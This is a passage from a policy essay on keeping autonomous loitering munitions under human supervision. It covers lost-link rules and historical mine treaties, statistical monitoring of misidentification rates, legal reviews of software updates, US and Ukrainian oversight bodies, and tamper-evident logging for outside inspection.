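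Letting the munitions go on searching is easiest to defend where civilians are very unlikely to appear, such as in a closed area of sea. The chance that a civilian vehicle enters the square between 08:20 and noon is 52%. The commander also cannot tell the munitions that a friendly company will cross the road at 10:00. The Pentagon's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost communications.

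### Finishing the attack in Ukraine

Jamming in Ukraine has made the ability to finish an attack without a link much more valuable. Small attack drones there often lose their link in the last few hundred metres, where jammers protect the target and the ground can block a low-flying drone's signal. With newer software, a pilot can pick a vehicle on the screen and the drone will follow it to impact even if the link fails.

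In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures explain the demand, but a drone that follows and strikes the wrong vehicle also counts as a hit. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits of this kind under a Pentagon contract.

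Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used similar methods on 1 June 2025, when it attacked bombers at Russian airfields with 117 drones. It later said that some drones had lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and detonated their warheads automatically at the designated target. The SBU's head ran the operation and President Zelensky oversaw it, so the approval came from the highest level. Parked bombers at a military airfield are also among the safest targets to attack without a link, because they are plainly military and the planners had months to study them.

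Much less is public about who approves such attacks at the front. The defence ministry approves types of drone for service, and in most published accounts the pilot chooses the target. They rarely mention which commander may allow a drone to finish an attack without a link, or whether the pilot needs permission. Front-line units may not follow the same procedure as a presidential operation.

These drones mostly finish an attack that a person started. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 raise a more serious problem because they searched for a type of object instead. Once software can recognise vehicles, a force under pressure may be tempted to let it also choose which one to attack next.

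Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. It would hardly suit munitions that circle for six hours, but it may remove the need for autonomy in short attacks.

### The mine rules of 1907

States dealt with a similar problem more than a century ago. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines, and many drifted into shipping routes. China, which was neutral, told a peace conference at The Hague in 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people in fishing and trading boats.

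The conference adopted a convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The convention entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). In the preamble, the states acknowledged that they could not yet forbid these mines, so they restricted them.

The text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian begins with three prohibitions. States may not lay unanchored mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

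A separate article covers anchored mines, which might stay dangerous for years. Warring states must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. This duty to notify does not cover unanchored mines, presumably because those should be harmless within the hour. After the war, each state must remove its own mines and tell its former enemy the location of any it anchored off that enemy's coast.

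The convention had large loopholes. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules applied only if every state in the war had joined, so a single outsider could release all the others from them. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship without being touched. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, but concludes that it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

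### Fences, guards and expiry dates

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) applies similar ideas to mines on land. It makes the party that uses a mine responsible for it, and gives armed forces a choice between watching anti-personnel mines and making them expire.

Long-lasting anti-personnel mines must lie in an area with a marked perimeter and a fence or similar protection, and soldiers must monitor it. Before leaving, the force must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. If enemy action drives the force out, it need not meet these duties until it regains control. Whoever gains control of the area must then protect civilians from the mines as far as feasible.

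Outside such areas, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up mechanism must deactivate most of the rest, for example by letting a battery run down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The same limits apply to all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Forces must record where they deliver scattered mines, and they must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

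### How far the mine rules carry over

Neither treaty covers the twelve munitions. The 1907 convention deals with contact mines and torpedoes, and the 1996 protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. A drone that landed beside the road and exploded when a vehicle passed would come much closer to that definition.

The principle that an uncontrolled weapon should soon become harmless also applies to autonomous munitions, but the one-hour limit for loose mines does not. A loose mine in a 4 km/h current drifts 4 km in an hour, a distance that a munition flying at 100 km/h covers in less than two and a half minutes. The munition also searches for targets, whereas a mine explodes only when a ship runs into it. However, the munition may be able to distinguish a tank from a tractor, while a contact mine cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry. The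 right limit therefore depends on how fast the munition moves, how well it recognises targets and how quickly civilians may arrive.

The torpedo rule is a closer match because a torpedo also moves towards a target. If the rule applied to the munitions, a munition whose attack failed while it had no link would not be allowed to select another vehicle.

Public notice of danger zones works less well. Shipowners could plan a route around a minefield, but refugees may never receive a warning. Announcing the square at 08:20 would tell the enemy where to expect an attack. Notice is more useful for aid organisations, nearby troops, and villagers who might find an unexploded munition the next day.

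The 1996 requirement for a back-up is worth adopting. If each munition had a 10% chance of operating past its expiry time, the chance of at least one of the twelve doing so would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If a separate back-up cut the failure rate to one in 1,000, that chance would fall to about 1.2%. Both figures assume that the munitions fail independently, which would not be true if they shared a software fault.

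The exception for enemy action would be a bad one to copy. It makes sense for soldiers whom the enemy has driven away from a minefield. But jamming is also enemy action, and if it excused a force from controlling its munitions, the rule requiring control would fail in the situation it was meant for.

### Who decides, who is told and who searches

The fleet authority should decide what the munition may do if it loses contact, and test each of these behaviours under jamming. The employing commander then selects one for the mission. Continuing to search without contact is risky enough that a higher commander should have to approve it, and the order should name that commander.

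When the link fails at 08:20, each operator logs the time and the last known position of their munitions, tries the back-up channel and tells the commander. The commander informs the brigade, friendly troops near the square and the air defence units on the return route, which might otherwise shoot the munitions down. Someone who can reach the clinic warns its staff. At 08:30 the munitions stop attacking, if they have not already done so, and start back.

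If the link recovers at 08:45, the munitions should stay on hold. Devitt expects a system to supply a record of its actions once communications resume. Operators need to read that record before anyone considers granting a new authority. The commander must also have the square checked again. If that takes five minutes, the operators will see the refugees arrive while every munition is still on hold.

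If two of twelve munitions fail to land, the commander should treat both as dangerous until their fuel must have run out, and should keep troops away from places where they may have fallen. Devitt's directives include plans for retrieving damaged equipment, so the order should name the officer who leads the search. Where friendly forces hold the ground, that officer sends bomb-disposal specialists. Quick recovery keeps the explosive away from civilians and may preserve the munition's log for an inquiry.

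If the munitions lie in enemy territory, a search could kill more people than it saves. The battalion then has to record the likely area and keep the record safe. Under a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, the party that controls the territory is responsible for clearing it, and the force that used the weapons should share what it knows and help where feasible.

The battalion should report the lost link to the fleet authority even if all twelve munitions return, because the cause may be a faulty radio rather than the ridge or an enemy jammer.

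## Keeping a weapon type under supervision between missions

If eleven other battalions also report losing their links, the fleet authority can tell that the radio is at fault rather than the ridge. It also has to pool reports of misidentifications, because all recognition software occasionally makes such errors and no single commander sees enough attacks to know whether the errors are becoming more common.

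A weapon type can start to perform worse even if nobody changes it. Engineers trained its software on particular pictures, and the scenes its sensors record in the field may gradually diverge from them. Engineers call this data drift. For example, snow may fall, or farmers may bring out harvesters that were in the barn when the pictures were taken.

The fleet authority supervises a weapon type between missions in a repeating cycle. It collects results from all units, compares them with the test results, investigates any difference, and restricts or grounds the type if necessary. Engineers then correct the fault, testers check the new version, and the authority releases it.

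The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, extends testing into a weapon's years of service. Every test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or the environment that may require more tests. The program manager, who runs the weapon's development and purchase, must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The manual gives no figure for how far a weapon's performance may decline, so the program manager chooses one, although a strict criterion could cause trouble for the manager's own program.

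### What to count

Suppose the software picks the wrong vehicle in 6% of its dives, or an average of three in every 50. If operators stop 80% of those wrong dives, an average of 0.6 end in a strike. A fleet authority that counted only wrong strikes would find about one in every 80 dives and might conclude that the software was doing well. Units therefore have to report aborted dives too. They should send the video so that the authority can tell the wrong dives from those at real tanks. In the figures below, an attack means any dive, whether or not an operator stopped it.

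Units also have to report the attacks that went well, since a list of errors alone does not give an error rate. Each record must include the place, the season and the software version. If nobody could establish what a munition hit, the unit should record the result as "unknown", because counting such attacks as successes would make the weapon look better than it is. The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would need records of ordinary attacks alongside it.

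### A clean record of 300 attacks

Suppose the fleet authority has records of 300 attacks without a single misidentification. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After *n* attacks with no errors, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/300.

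At a misidentification rate of 1% per attack, a mission in which all twelve munitions dive has an 11% chance of at least one misidentification. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to 0.1%, the authority would need about 3,000 attacks without an error, or 250 such missions.

The rule assumes that investigators established what each munition had attacked. If they did so for only 100 of the 300 attacks, the limit rises to 3%. It also rises to 3% if the 300 attacks were divided equally among three versions of the software, because only 100 of them tested the version now in use. A force that updated its munitions every fortnight and made 50 attacks between updates would replace each version before its record could show a rate below about 6%. Results from older versions still have some value if an update was small, but the authority has to justify applying them to the new version.

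### Setting an alarm

Suppose testers measured a misidentification rate of 2% before fielding, and the authority wants to know if it has risen to 6%. It examines the results in batches of 50 attacks, where it should expect on average one error per batch at 2% and three at 6%. The actual number will vary a good deal by chance, so the authority has to choose how many errors in a batch will set off an alarm.

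| Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm (rate still 2%) | Chance of catching the change (rate now 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in 50 | 26% | 81% |
| 3 errors in 50 | 8% | 58% |
| 4 errors in 50 | 2% | 35% |

An alarm set at four errors per batch rarely gives false alarms, but if the error rate tripled, it would fail to sound in about two batches out of three. It would take about 140 attacks on average to sound, and by then the munitions would have picked the wrong vehicle eight or nine times. If units reported only half their errors, the chance of catching the change in one batch would fall from 35% to about 6%.

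Larger batches make a change easier to detect. With 200 attacks and an alarm at nine errors, the chance of a false alarm is still 2%, but the chance of catching the change is 85%. The authority has to wait longer for the result, though, and 200 attacks at a 6% error rate would include about twelve misidentifications.

Quality inspectors in factories often keep a running total instead of using fixed batches, which lets them catch a cluster of errors that would fall across two batches. The total starts at zero and never goes below it. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, the authority would add 1.10 for each error and subtract 0.042 for each correct attack, so about 26 correct attacks cancel one error. With a limit of 3, three errors within ten attacks will set off the alarm, and so will four within 37. The authority can simulate different limits before choosing one.

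The number of errors that sets off an alarm should depend on what the alarm leads to. If two errors in 50 only lead an analyst to review the videos, a false alarm wastes a day's work. A false alarm that grounds the type could leave troops without a weapon they need, so automatic grounding should require more errors. Some errors, such as mistaking a school bus for a target, should start an investigation the first time they happen.

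### Restricting or grounding the type

When the alarm sounds, investigators should first check whether the missions have changed. Suppose the software misidentifies 1% of its targets on open ground and 8% on farmland. If one attack in seven takes place over farmland, the overall rate is 2%. If the front moves and five in seven take place over farmland, the overall rate rises to 6%, even though the software's error rate on each type of terrain is the same as before.

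In that case the authority could restrict the type to open ground, where it still works well. If the errors began the week a new version went out and appear on every kind of terrain, the authority should return the munitions to the previous version. Under the manual, testers must support ways to do this, including automatic alerts and the ability to fall back on earlier versions or safer modes. The authority should ground the type if it cannot find the cause or if no restriction would remove that cause.

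Grounding may also lead to more civilian deaths. A battalion without its munitions may use artillery instead, and unguided shells could kill more people on the road than munitions that pick the wrong vehicle in 6% of attacks. The authority has to compare the faulty weapon with whatever units would use in its place.

After an Osprey tiltrotor crashed off Japan on 29 November 2023, killing all eight people on board, the US services grounded the type within about a week and did not let it fly again until March 2024. The dead were American airmen, and other crews were due to fly the same type. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a tractor for a target, it usually kills strangers, whose families have no contact with the people who run the program. The fleet authority is unlikely to come under the same pressure to ground the weapon, so it needs written criteria that oblige it to act.

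### Correcting, retesting and releasing

To correct the fault, engineers might add pictures of farm vehicles to the training data and retrain the software. But as the manual points out, training on the same data more than once can produce different models. A new version that recognises tractors may have become worse at something else, such as telling enemy tanks from friendly ones. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as the one the weapon failed.

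The manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never receive and that shares no examples with theirs. The set has to include unfamiliar examples, since the weapon will encounter some. To show with 95% confidence that the new version errs less than 2% of the time, testers could give it 149 cases and require it to get them all right (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049). A version whose true error rate is 2% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, so repeated attempts need a stricter pass mark.

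Testers should also examine the version of the software that will run on the weapon, because engineers sometimes compress a model to fit a small computer. The manual requires an evaluation of the effects of compression. The authority could then release the new version to one battalion first and compare that battalion's results with those of the others.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers train software on labelled examples. A munition's vehicle-recognition software is probably trained this way. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, because test procedures for them were not mature enough in 2024. It would therefore only partly cover a munition that had learned its search tactics through reinforcement learning.

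Newer rules emphasise speed. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September and applies to almost all Pentagon software, including software in weapons. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The rules treat software as "never done" and testing as continuous rather than a final check, and they delegate decisions to the lowest practical level.

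Correcting the tractor fault in a week instead of a year would help, but a finished version still needs to pass at least one check before it goes into an armed munition. The rules allow for such a check because they keep operational evaluation separate from development testing and call for formal evidence to support fielding decisions. Testers must also accept operational telemetry, the data a system sends back while it runs, if it is realistic enough. The fleet authority's records of attacks could therefore count as test evidence.

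The AI section of the Pentagon's software development procedures deals mainly with programmers who use AI to write code, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and must keep monitoring how AI-enabled capabilities perform in operation. The software that picks a munition's targets ought to count as safety-critical, because a mistake in it can kill somebody, just as a faulty fuse can.

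### When an update needs a new legal review

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention updates. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews extends the duty to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and to weapons that it modifies after they pass a review.

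A sensible rule is to require a full review only when a software update changes a fact the reviewers relied on, rather than for every patch.

| Change to the munitions | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate fuel gauge | No | It does not affect which targets they attack |
| Retraining with more pictures of tractors | A short check, and a full review if test results fall outside the range the reviewers assumed | The targets stay the same but the errors may not |
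| Supply lorries added as a target type | Yes | Civilians use similar lorries |
| Permission to keep searching after lost contact | Yes | Nobody could suspend an attack |
| Software that retrains itself on each mission | Yes, before the first use | Lawyers cannot examine versions that do not exist yet |
| No update, but the error rate triples | Arguably | The reviewers approved a more accurate weapon |

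The last row is the hardest. Under Article 36, a state must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, and the answer may depend on how often the weapon hits the wrong people. A munition that errs in 2% of attacks might be lawful near a village where one that errs in 20% would not be. A state could argue that this weapon is not new and so needs no second review. Even if that is right, commanders must still take feasible precautions when choosing weapons, and they cannot do that with an outdated error rate.

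Reviewers could avoid much of the argument over when a weapon needs a new review by listing their assumptions, such as an error rate below 3%, open ground, a working link and qualified operators. The fleet authority could then release updates within those limits without a new review, but would have to tell the lawyers whenever an update took the weapon outside them or an alarm indicated that it had left them. Updates every fortnight could otherwise mean 26 reviews a year, so some arrangement of this kind is probably unavoidable.

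The American directive on autonomy similarly requires testers to check that a software change has not weakened critical safety features. An already approved weapon needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially. The word "substantially" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much a series of small updates may change a weapon before it needs that review.

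### An officer who answers for the risk

These procedures depend on somebody deciding each month whether the weapon is still fit to use, and Britain assigns that decision to an individual. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a safety study completed the year before the crash had missed the danger, that the Ministry of Defence had neglected safety in pursuit of financial targets, and that responsibility for airworthiness was spread too widely.

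British military aviation then introduced duty holders, named officers who answer personally for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. They serve at three levels, from the commander of a base or similar unit up to the head of the service. Duty holders must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they cannot, they must stop the activity or refer the risk to the next level. A separate engineering authority is responsible for the design's safety, so a duty holder can refuse to operate an aircraft that the engineers consider sound.

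For the munitions, the duty holder might be a general whose command includes all the battalions that use them. That officer would receive the error rates and decide whether to keep using the type. In the American system, the program manager answers for delivering the weapon and the battalion commander for a mission. The duty holder would answer for all use of the type.

The system grew out of accidents, and it does not fit targeting well. A duty holder weighs the risk to crews and to people under the flight path. It is less clear that the duty holder would also weigh the risk to a family on a tractor in enemy territory, since a munition that hit the tractor would have worked as designed and struck the vehicle it selected. A force that adopted the system for autonomous weapons would have to state explicitly that the duty covers misidentification.

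The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. It also requires teams to manage a system's risks throughout its life, including after it enters service. The officer oversees all of an organisation's AI, from personnel software to weapons, and so cannot replace somebody who knows one munition well and can stop its use.

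### Where to put the fleet authority

A government can place the fleet authority within each armed service, in a procurement office or in a dedicated command. The United States is trying elements of all three.

On 5 August 2026 the Department of the Navy (2026) announced its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, who brings together their development, requirements and acquisition. A service trains its own operators and knows the conditions in which they work, which helps in an investigation. But when several services use the same weapon, each holds only part of the results. If four services each make 50 attacks with the same munition, each has a 35% chance of noticing that the error rate has risen from 2% to 6%. Someone reviewing all 200 attacks together would have an 85% chance. There is an 82% chance that at least one service would notice on its own, but it might ground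 the munition while the other three kept using it.

The Pentagon had created a central office five weeks earlier. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo of 29 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put a single manager in charge of developing, buying, fielding and sustaining most unmanned and autonomous systems. The manager answers to the deputy secretary. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the office covers small and medium drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and swarming software, while the largest aircraft programs stay with the services. The twelve munitions would probably belong to the new office.

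The manager decides whether a program may advance, sets safety certification standards and oversees operational testing. The manager may also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. This is close to a power to ground a weapon type, but the memo excludes authority over the operational employment of forces. The manager could clearly stop further deliveries of a faulty munition, but may not be able to forbid a battalion to launch those it already has.

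A dedicated command could close that gap. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). US Special Operations Command already has such authorities and buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth wants the new command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*), and these component commands could pass on reports from units.

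The command does not exist yet. Vincent later reported that a memo of 30 November sets 7 January as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operation. The Pentagon needs legislation to create the command in full, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. It is unclear how the command and the portfolio manager would share their work, or which of them would keep the error rates.

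Ukraine has gone further than the United States in creating a dedicated organisation. In 2024 it made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces, with their own combat units. Lessons from the front can reach drone makers within days. Drone units also send in video of their strikes under a government scheme, which gives Ukraine part of what a fleet authority needs. Units earn points for verified hits and can exchange them for more drones, so they have little reason to submit video of a drone that chose the wrong vehicle. A force could copy the scheme and also give points for well-documented errors.

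| Home of the fleet authority | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each service | Close to operators and their training | Splits the results, and services may act differently on the same fault |
| Procurement office | Controls money, contracts and new versions | May lack authority over weapons already with units |
| Dedicated command | Can stop both deliveries and launches | Judges weapons whose success it also has to deliver |

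### Whether a body built for speed can ground a weapon

The American command and portfolio manager both exist to get weapons into service quickly. Under the June memo, "speed of execution is paramount" for the departments that support the manager. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes, is to "rapidly build and sustain" cost-effective, scalable unmanned capabilities.

There is a reasonable case for giving such a body the power to ground a weapon type. It has the engineers, contracts and money to correct faults as well as find them. A scandal over dead refugees could also damage its program more than a month's grounding would. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to maximise the ability to adapt, and withdrawing a version that does not work is part of adapting.

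However, the benefits of speed are visible every month, while the harm from a higher error rate may not appear even in good records until after 140 attacks. The memo requires the manager to give the deputy secretary monthly progress updates and quarterly briefings on program status, production milestones and operational test outcomes, but it does not list errors in the field as a subject. An official who reports on production every quarter, and on misidentifications only if somebody asks, will find it easier to explain away the fifth error in a batch than to stop the production line. Haddon-Cave's account of the Nimrod shows how competent people can start explaining away problems when their targets concern cost and delivery.

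A body charged with rapid adoption can therefore have the power to ground a weapon, but it should not be the only one with that power. A duty holder or a test office could have it too, and both authorities would have to agree before the weapon returned to service. The rule for stopping and resuming an attack during a mission is similar. The second authority would sometimes ground a weapon that was working properly, and a force in a desperate fight might resent the delay. In such a case, the defense secretary could overrule the grounding, provided the decision and the reasons went on record.

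In the United States, the obvious candidate to supervise a weapon type between missions is DOT&E, the operational test office, which reports independently on the tests it oversees. It is becoming less able to do even its present work. Hegseth cut its civilian jobs from 126 to 30 in 2025. According to a Government Accountability Office report that Scanlon describes, it now oversees only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track buying route. Overseeing all of them would give it nearly four programs per civilian employee, not counting programs on other routes. The two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would reduce its capacity further, and the Senate committee's draft would give it more to check.

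DOT&E also has no general power to suspend the use of a weapon in service, and the June memo has the portfolio manager oversee operational tests within the portfolio. Congress would have to give DOT&E both staff and authority before the office could halt a weapon's use. A body outside the armed forces would be more independent still, but it would probably take longer to get the data.

### What suppliers can see, change and refuse

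Both the fleet authority and a test office depend heavily on the company that made the software. Its engineers need field recordings to correct the tractor fault. Those recordings also show where units operate and how they fight, and the company may sell a similar munition to other countries. Harper reports that officials want suppliers of AI tools that help write Pentagon software to guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models. A munitions contract could include a similar clause for strike video.

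The government also needs access to the supplier's data and models. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers work with the program manager on contract terms that give them enough access to training data, trained models and training methods to check the developer's results. The September software rules require contracts to grant access to performance metrics and the supporting data, including from subcontractors. Metrics can show that the error rate rose in May, but an investigator may need the model and its training data to find out why. The government should secure these rights before it buys the weapon, because a supplier can charge a high price for access once thousands of munitions are in service.

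Suppliers should not be able to change a fielded munition on their own. If a supplier sent updates straight to the twelve munitions, as many companies do with phones and cars, a battalion could launch six with the version it had trained on and six with another, and the fleet authority would no longer know which version had caused which error. The September rules require a verifiable record of how developers built each piece of software and who has handled it since. The munition could check that record and reject any version that did not also carry the fleet authority's electronic signature.

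A supplier may also refuse to cooperate. In September 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to the Crimean coast for an attack with sea drones. Anthropic's refusal to drop its safeguards is a more recent example. Such refusals may be justified, and a company that declines to supply an unsafe weapon helps the fleet authority. But they cause difficulty when a force already depends on the product. A supplier that went bankrupt or lost interest in an old model would also leave the force with munitions that nobody could correct. The fleet authority can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the model, the training data and the tools, and by checking occasionally that another team can build a working version from them.

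Sometimes the supplier will be the first to learn of a fault, from its own tests or from another army that uses the same software. It may lose a future contract if it reports the fault, so the supply contract should set a deadline for telling the fleet authority, perhaps one day, and a penalty for missing it that is larger than the supplier's loss from a grounding.

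## Checking the supervisors from outside the chain of command

The battalion, the fleet authority and the supplier would all suffer if an inquiry found that nobody had really been supervising the munitions, so somebody with no stake in the mission should be able to check the supervision. That person will usually arrive after the mission, when the operators remember only parts of their watch, and will depend on records.

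### What the log has to contain

A list of launches, targets and hits is enough to establish what the munitions did, but an inspector also has to establish how well the people supervising them did their jobs. If no civilians happen to enter the target area, a mission with three inattentive operators may have the same results as one with three alert ones.

| Record | Example from the mission | What an inspector can check |
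|---|---|---|
| Limits in force | 08:53: no attacks within 300 m of the road | Whether each attack was within the limits at that moment |
| Renewals | 08:30: commander renews for 30 minutes; no vehicles on the road | Whether anyone checked the square first |
| Alerts | 08:51: munition 7 marks a vehicle as armoured | How long the operator took to respond |
| Interventions | 08:52: operator pauses munition 7 because of refugees | Who stopped it, and who later let it resume |
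| Contact | 08:40 to 08:43: no picture from munition 8 | Whether anybody could have intervened |
| Target data | Image, classification, confidence score, software version | Whether the software had identified the vehicle correctly |

The log should also include the name of the person in each seat and a copy of what the operator's screen showed. If the munition's camera recorded people beside a tractor but the screen did not show them, it would be unfair to judge the operator by the camera's footage.

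An inspector can use the times in the log to detect supervision that existed only on paper. Suppose a proper check of the square takes five minutes, but the commander approved each of the eleven renewals within five seconds of the request, with no reconnaissance beforehand. The inspector can conclude that the commander was not checking, even if nobody was hurt.

Attention is harder to verify, because an open video feed does not prove that anyone was watching it. Unannounced tests with simulated dives are better evidence, so their results belong in the log too. The tests also catch operators who acknowledge every alert immediately and look at it later.

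The video is easy to store. Twelve feeds at 2 megabits a second for six hours come to about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Preserving a record of the attack itself is harder, because a munition destroys its own recorder when it explodes. While the link works, the operators' station has a copy. Once the link is lost, supervisors can no longer control the munition, and the only record of its attack may be on board. The munition could send one image and its position over a back-up channel just before impact, or another munition could film the attack. If neither works, the inspector has to rely on wreckage and witnesses.

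### Who holds the log

If the battalion has the only copy of the evidence, the people under scrutiny control it. Even if they are honest, they may lose it, for example by recording over an old file.

Engineers can make tampering detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character in the data produces a different fingerprint. If each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, anyone who changes the 08:52 entry breaks the match with the next one. Somebody who controls the whole log could still recompute all the later fingerprints, so the operators' station should send the latest one to an outside body every ten minutes. Over six hours that makes 36 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, a little more than a kilobyte, and they don't reveal where the munitions are. The station could send messages all day so that their timing doesn't show when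 a mission is under way.

Matching fingerprints show that nobody has changed the entries since the station sent them, but not that the entries were true. Nor can fingerprints be used to restore a log that the battalion has deleted. The outside body therefore also needs an encrypted copy of the log, perhaps within a day of the mission, with a court holding the key.

A promise to hand over records later is a poor substitute for immediate access. From February 2021, Iran let International Atomic Energy Agency cameras keep filming at some nuclear sites but said it would hand over the recordings only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The sanctions stayed in place, and the agency's inspectors had still not seen the recordings when Iran began removing the cameras in June 2022.

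### The Dutch route to the prosecutor

The Netherlands already sends some records outside the chain of command. According to Verdiesen, the armed forces file an after-action report each time they use a weapon, and the report goes through the military police to the public prosecution service.

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, adds details from interviews. The commander writes the report, partly from brief notes made after the engagement. A military police officer attached to the mission forwards it, and the prosecutors decide whether to investigate. If they suspect a crime, the defence ministry has to stop its own inquiry.

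A battle damage assessment, based on a site visit or on drone or satellite images, may follow hours or days later. Unlike the report, it is optional. It can overturn the first account, for example by showing that people soldiers had reported as Taliban fighters were civilians.

The route's main strength is that every use of a weapon triggers a report, so nobody in the battalion has to decide whether an event deserves outside attention. But for autonomous weapons, "use" would need a definition. If only explosions count as use, the prosecutors will not hear about an operator who aborted a weapon's dive at a tractor, or about an hour when nobody was watching the weapon.

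Prosecutors also look for crimes, and many of a munition's mistakes would not be crimes. According to one of Schipper's interviewees, the ministry's own inquiries may find no civilian casualties, or casualties from a lawful attack, for which the ministry may choose to pay compensation. They may also find that an attack should never have happened because the intelligence was wrong, although nobody meant to break the law. An attack by a munition that mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle would probably fall into this last group, leaving the ministry to judge its own weapon and staff.

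Another weakness is that the commander writes the report. Schipper's interviewees said that the reports varied widely in quality and that some soldiers felt an honest account might betray a comrade. One example was Hawija in Iraq, where a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in June 2015 and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Initial reports recorded civilian harm as "none" instead of "unknown", and images of the damage went missing for a time. The Dutch government did not publicly confirm its part in the strike until November 2019.

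The ministry has since added moral dilemmas to training exercises and opened confidential channels for reporting concerns. Automatic logging would remove some of the temptation, because nobody has to write the log. But a munition's log ends at the explosion, so someone still has to find out who was killed or injured. Until then, the entry on the form should default to "unknown".

The rule that the ministry must stop its own inquiry protects the criminal case, but it could delay the search for a fault in the weapon. While prosecutors spend a year on one strike, the fleet authority needs the same log within days to find out whether other munitions have the fault. Civil aviation handles this by separating safety investigations from criminal ones, and a second copy of the log would let both go ahead.

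### The Glass Box method

Whoever receives the log needs something to compare it with, and the Glass Box method is a way to decide in advance what that will be. Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues presented the method in *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019). Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum adapted it to military surveillance drones in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (2021).

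The method checks only what goes into the drone's software and what comes out. Verdiesen and colleagues don't examine the software itself because manufacturers often keep it secret and because the people who have to act on the results may not have the technical training to understand it. The adapted method sets requirements for the operators as well as the drone.

In the *interpretation stage*, the people involved in the deployment, ideally including lawyers and operators, turn a broad value into norms. They then turn the norms into requirements that somebody can check. For the twelve munitions, they might produce this:

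| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Protect civilians |
| Norm | Attack only where somebody has recently checked for civilians |
| Requirement for the munition | Do not attack more than 30 minutes after the last renewal |
| Requirement for the commander | Count the vehicles on the road before each renewal |

Each step down the table depends on a judgement that meeting the lower item "counts as" meeting the one above it in a particular context. A check 30 minutes ago might count as recent on a quiet road but not on market day, so people have to redo the judgement whenever the context changes. Verdiesen and colleagues see this as a form of human oversight, because it makes the organisation consider the risks of each new situation. In practice, staff could avoid this work by copying the norms from last week's mission along with its limits.

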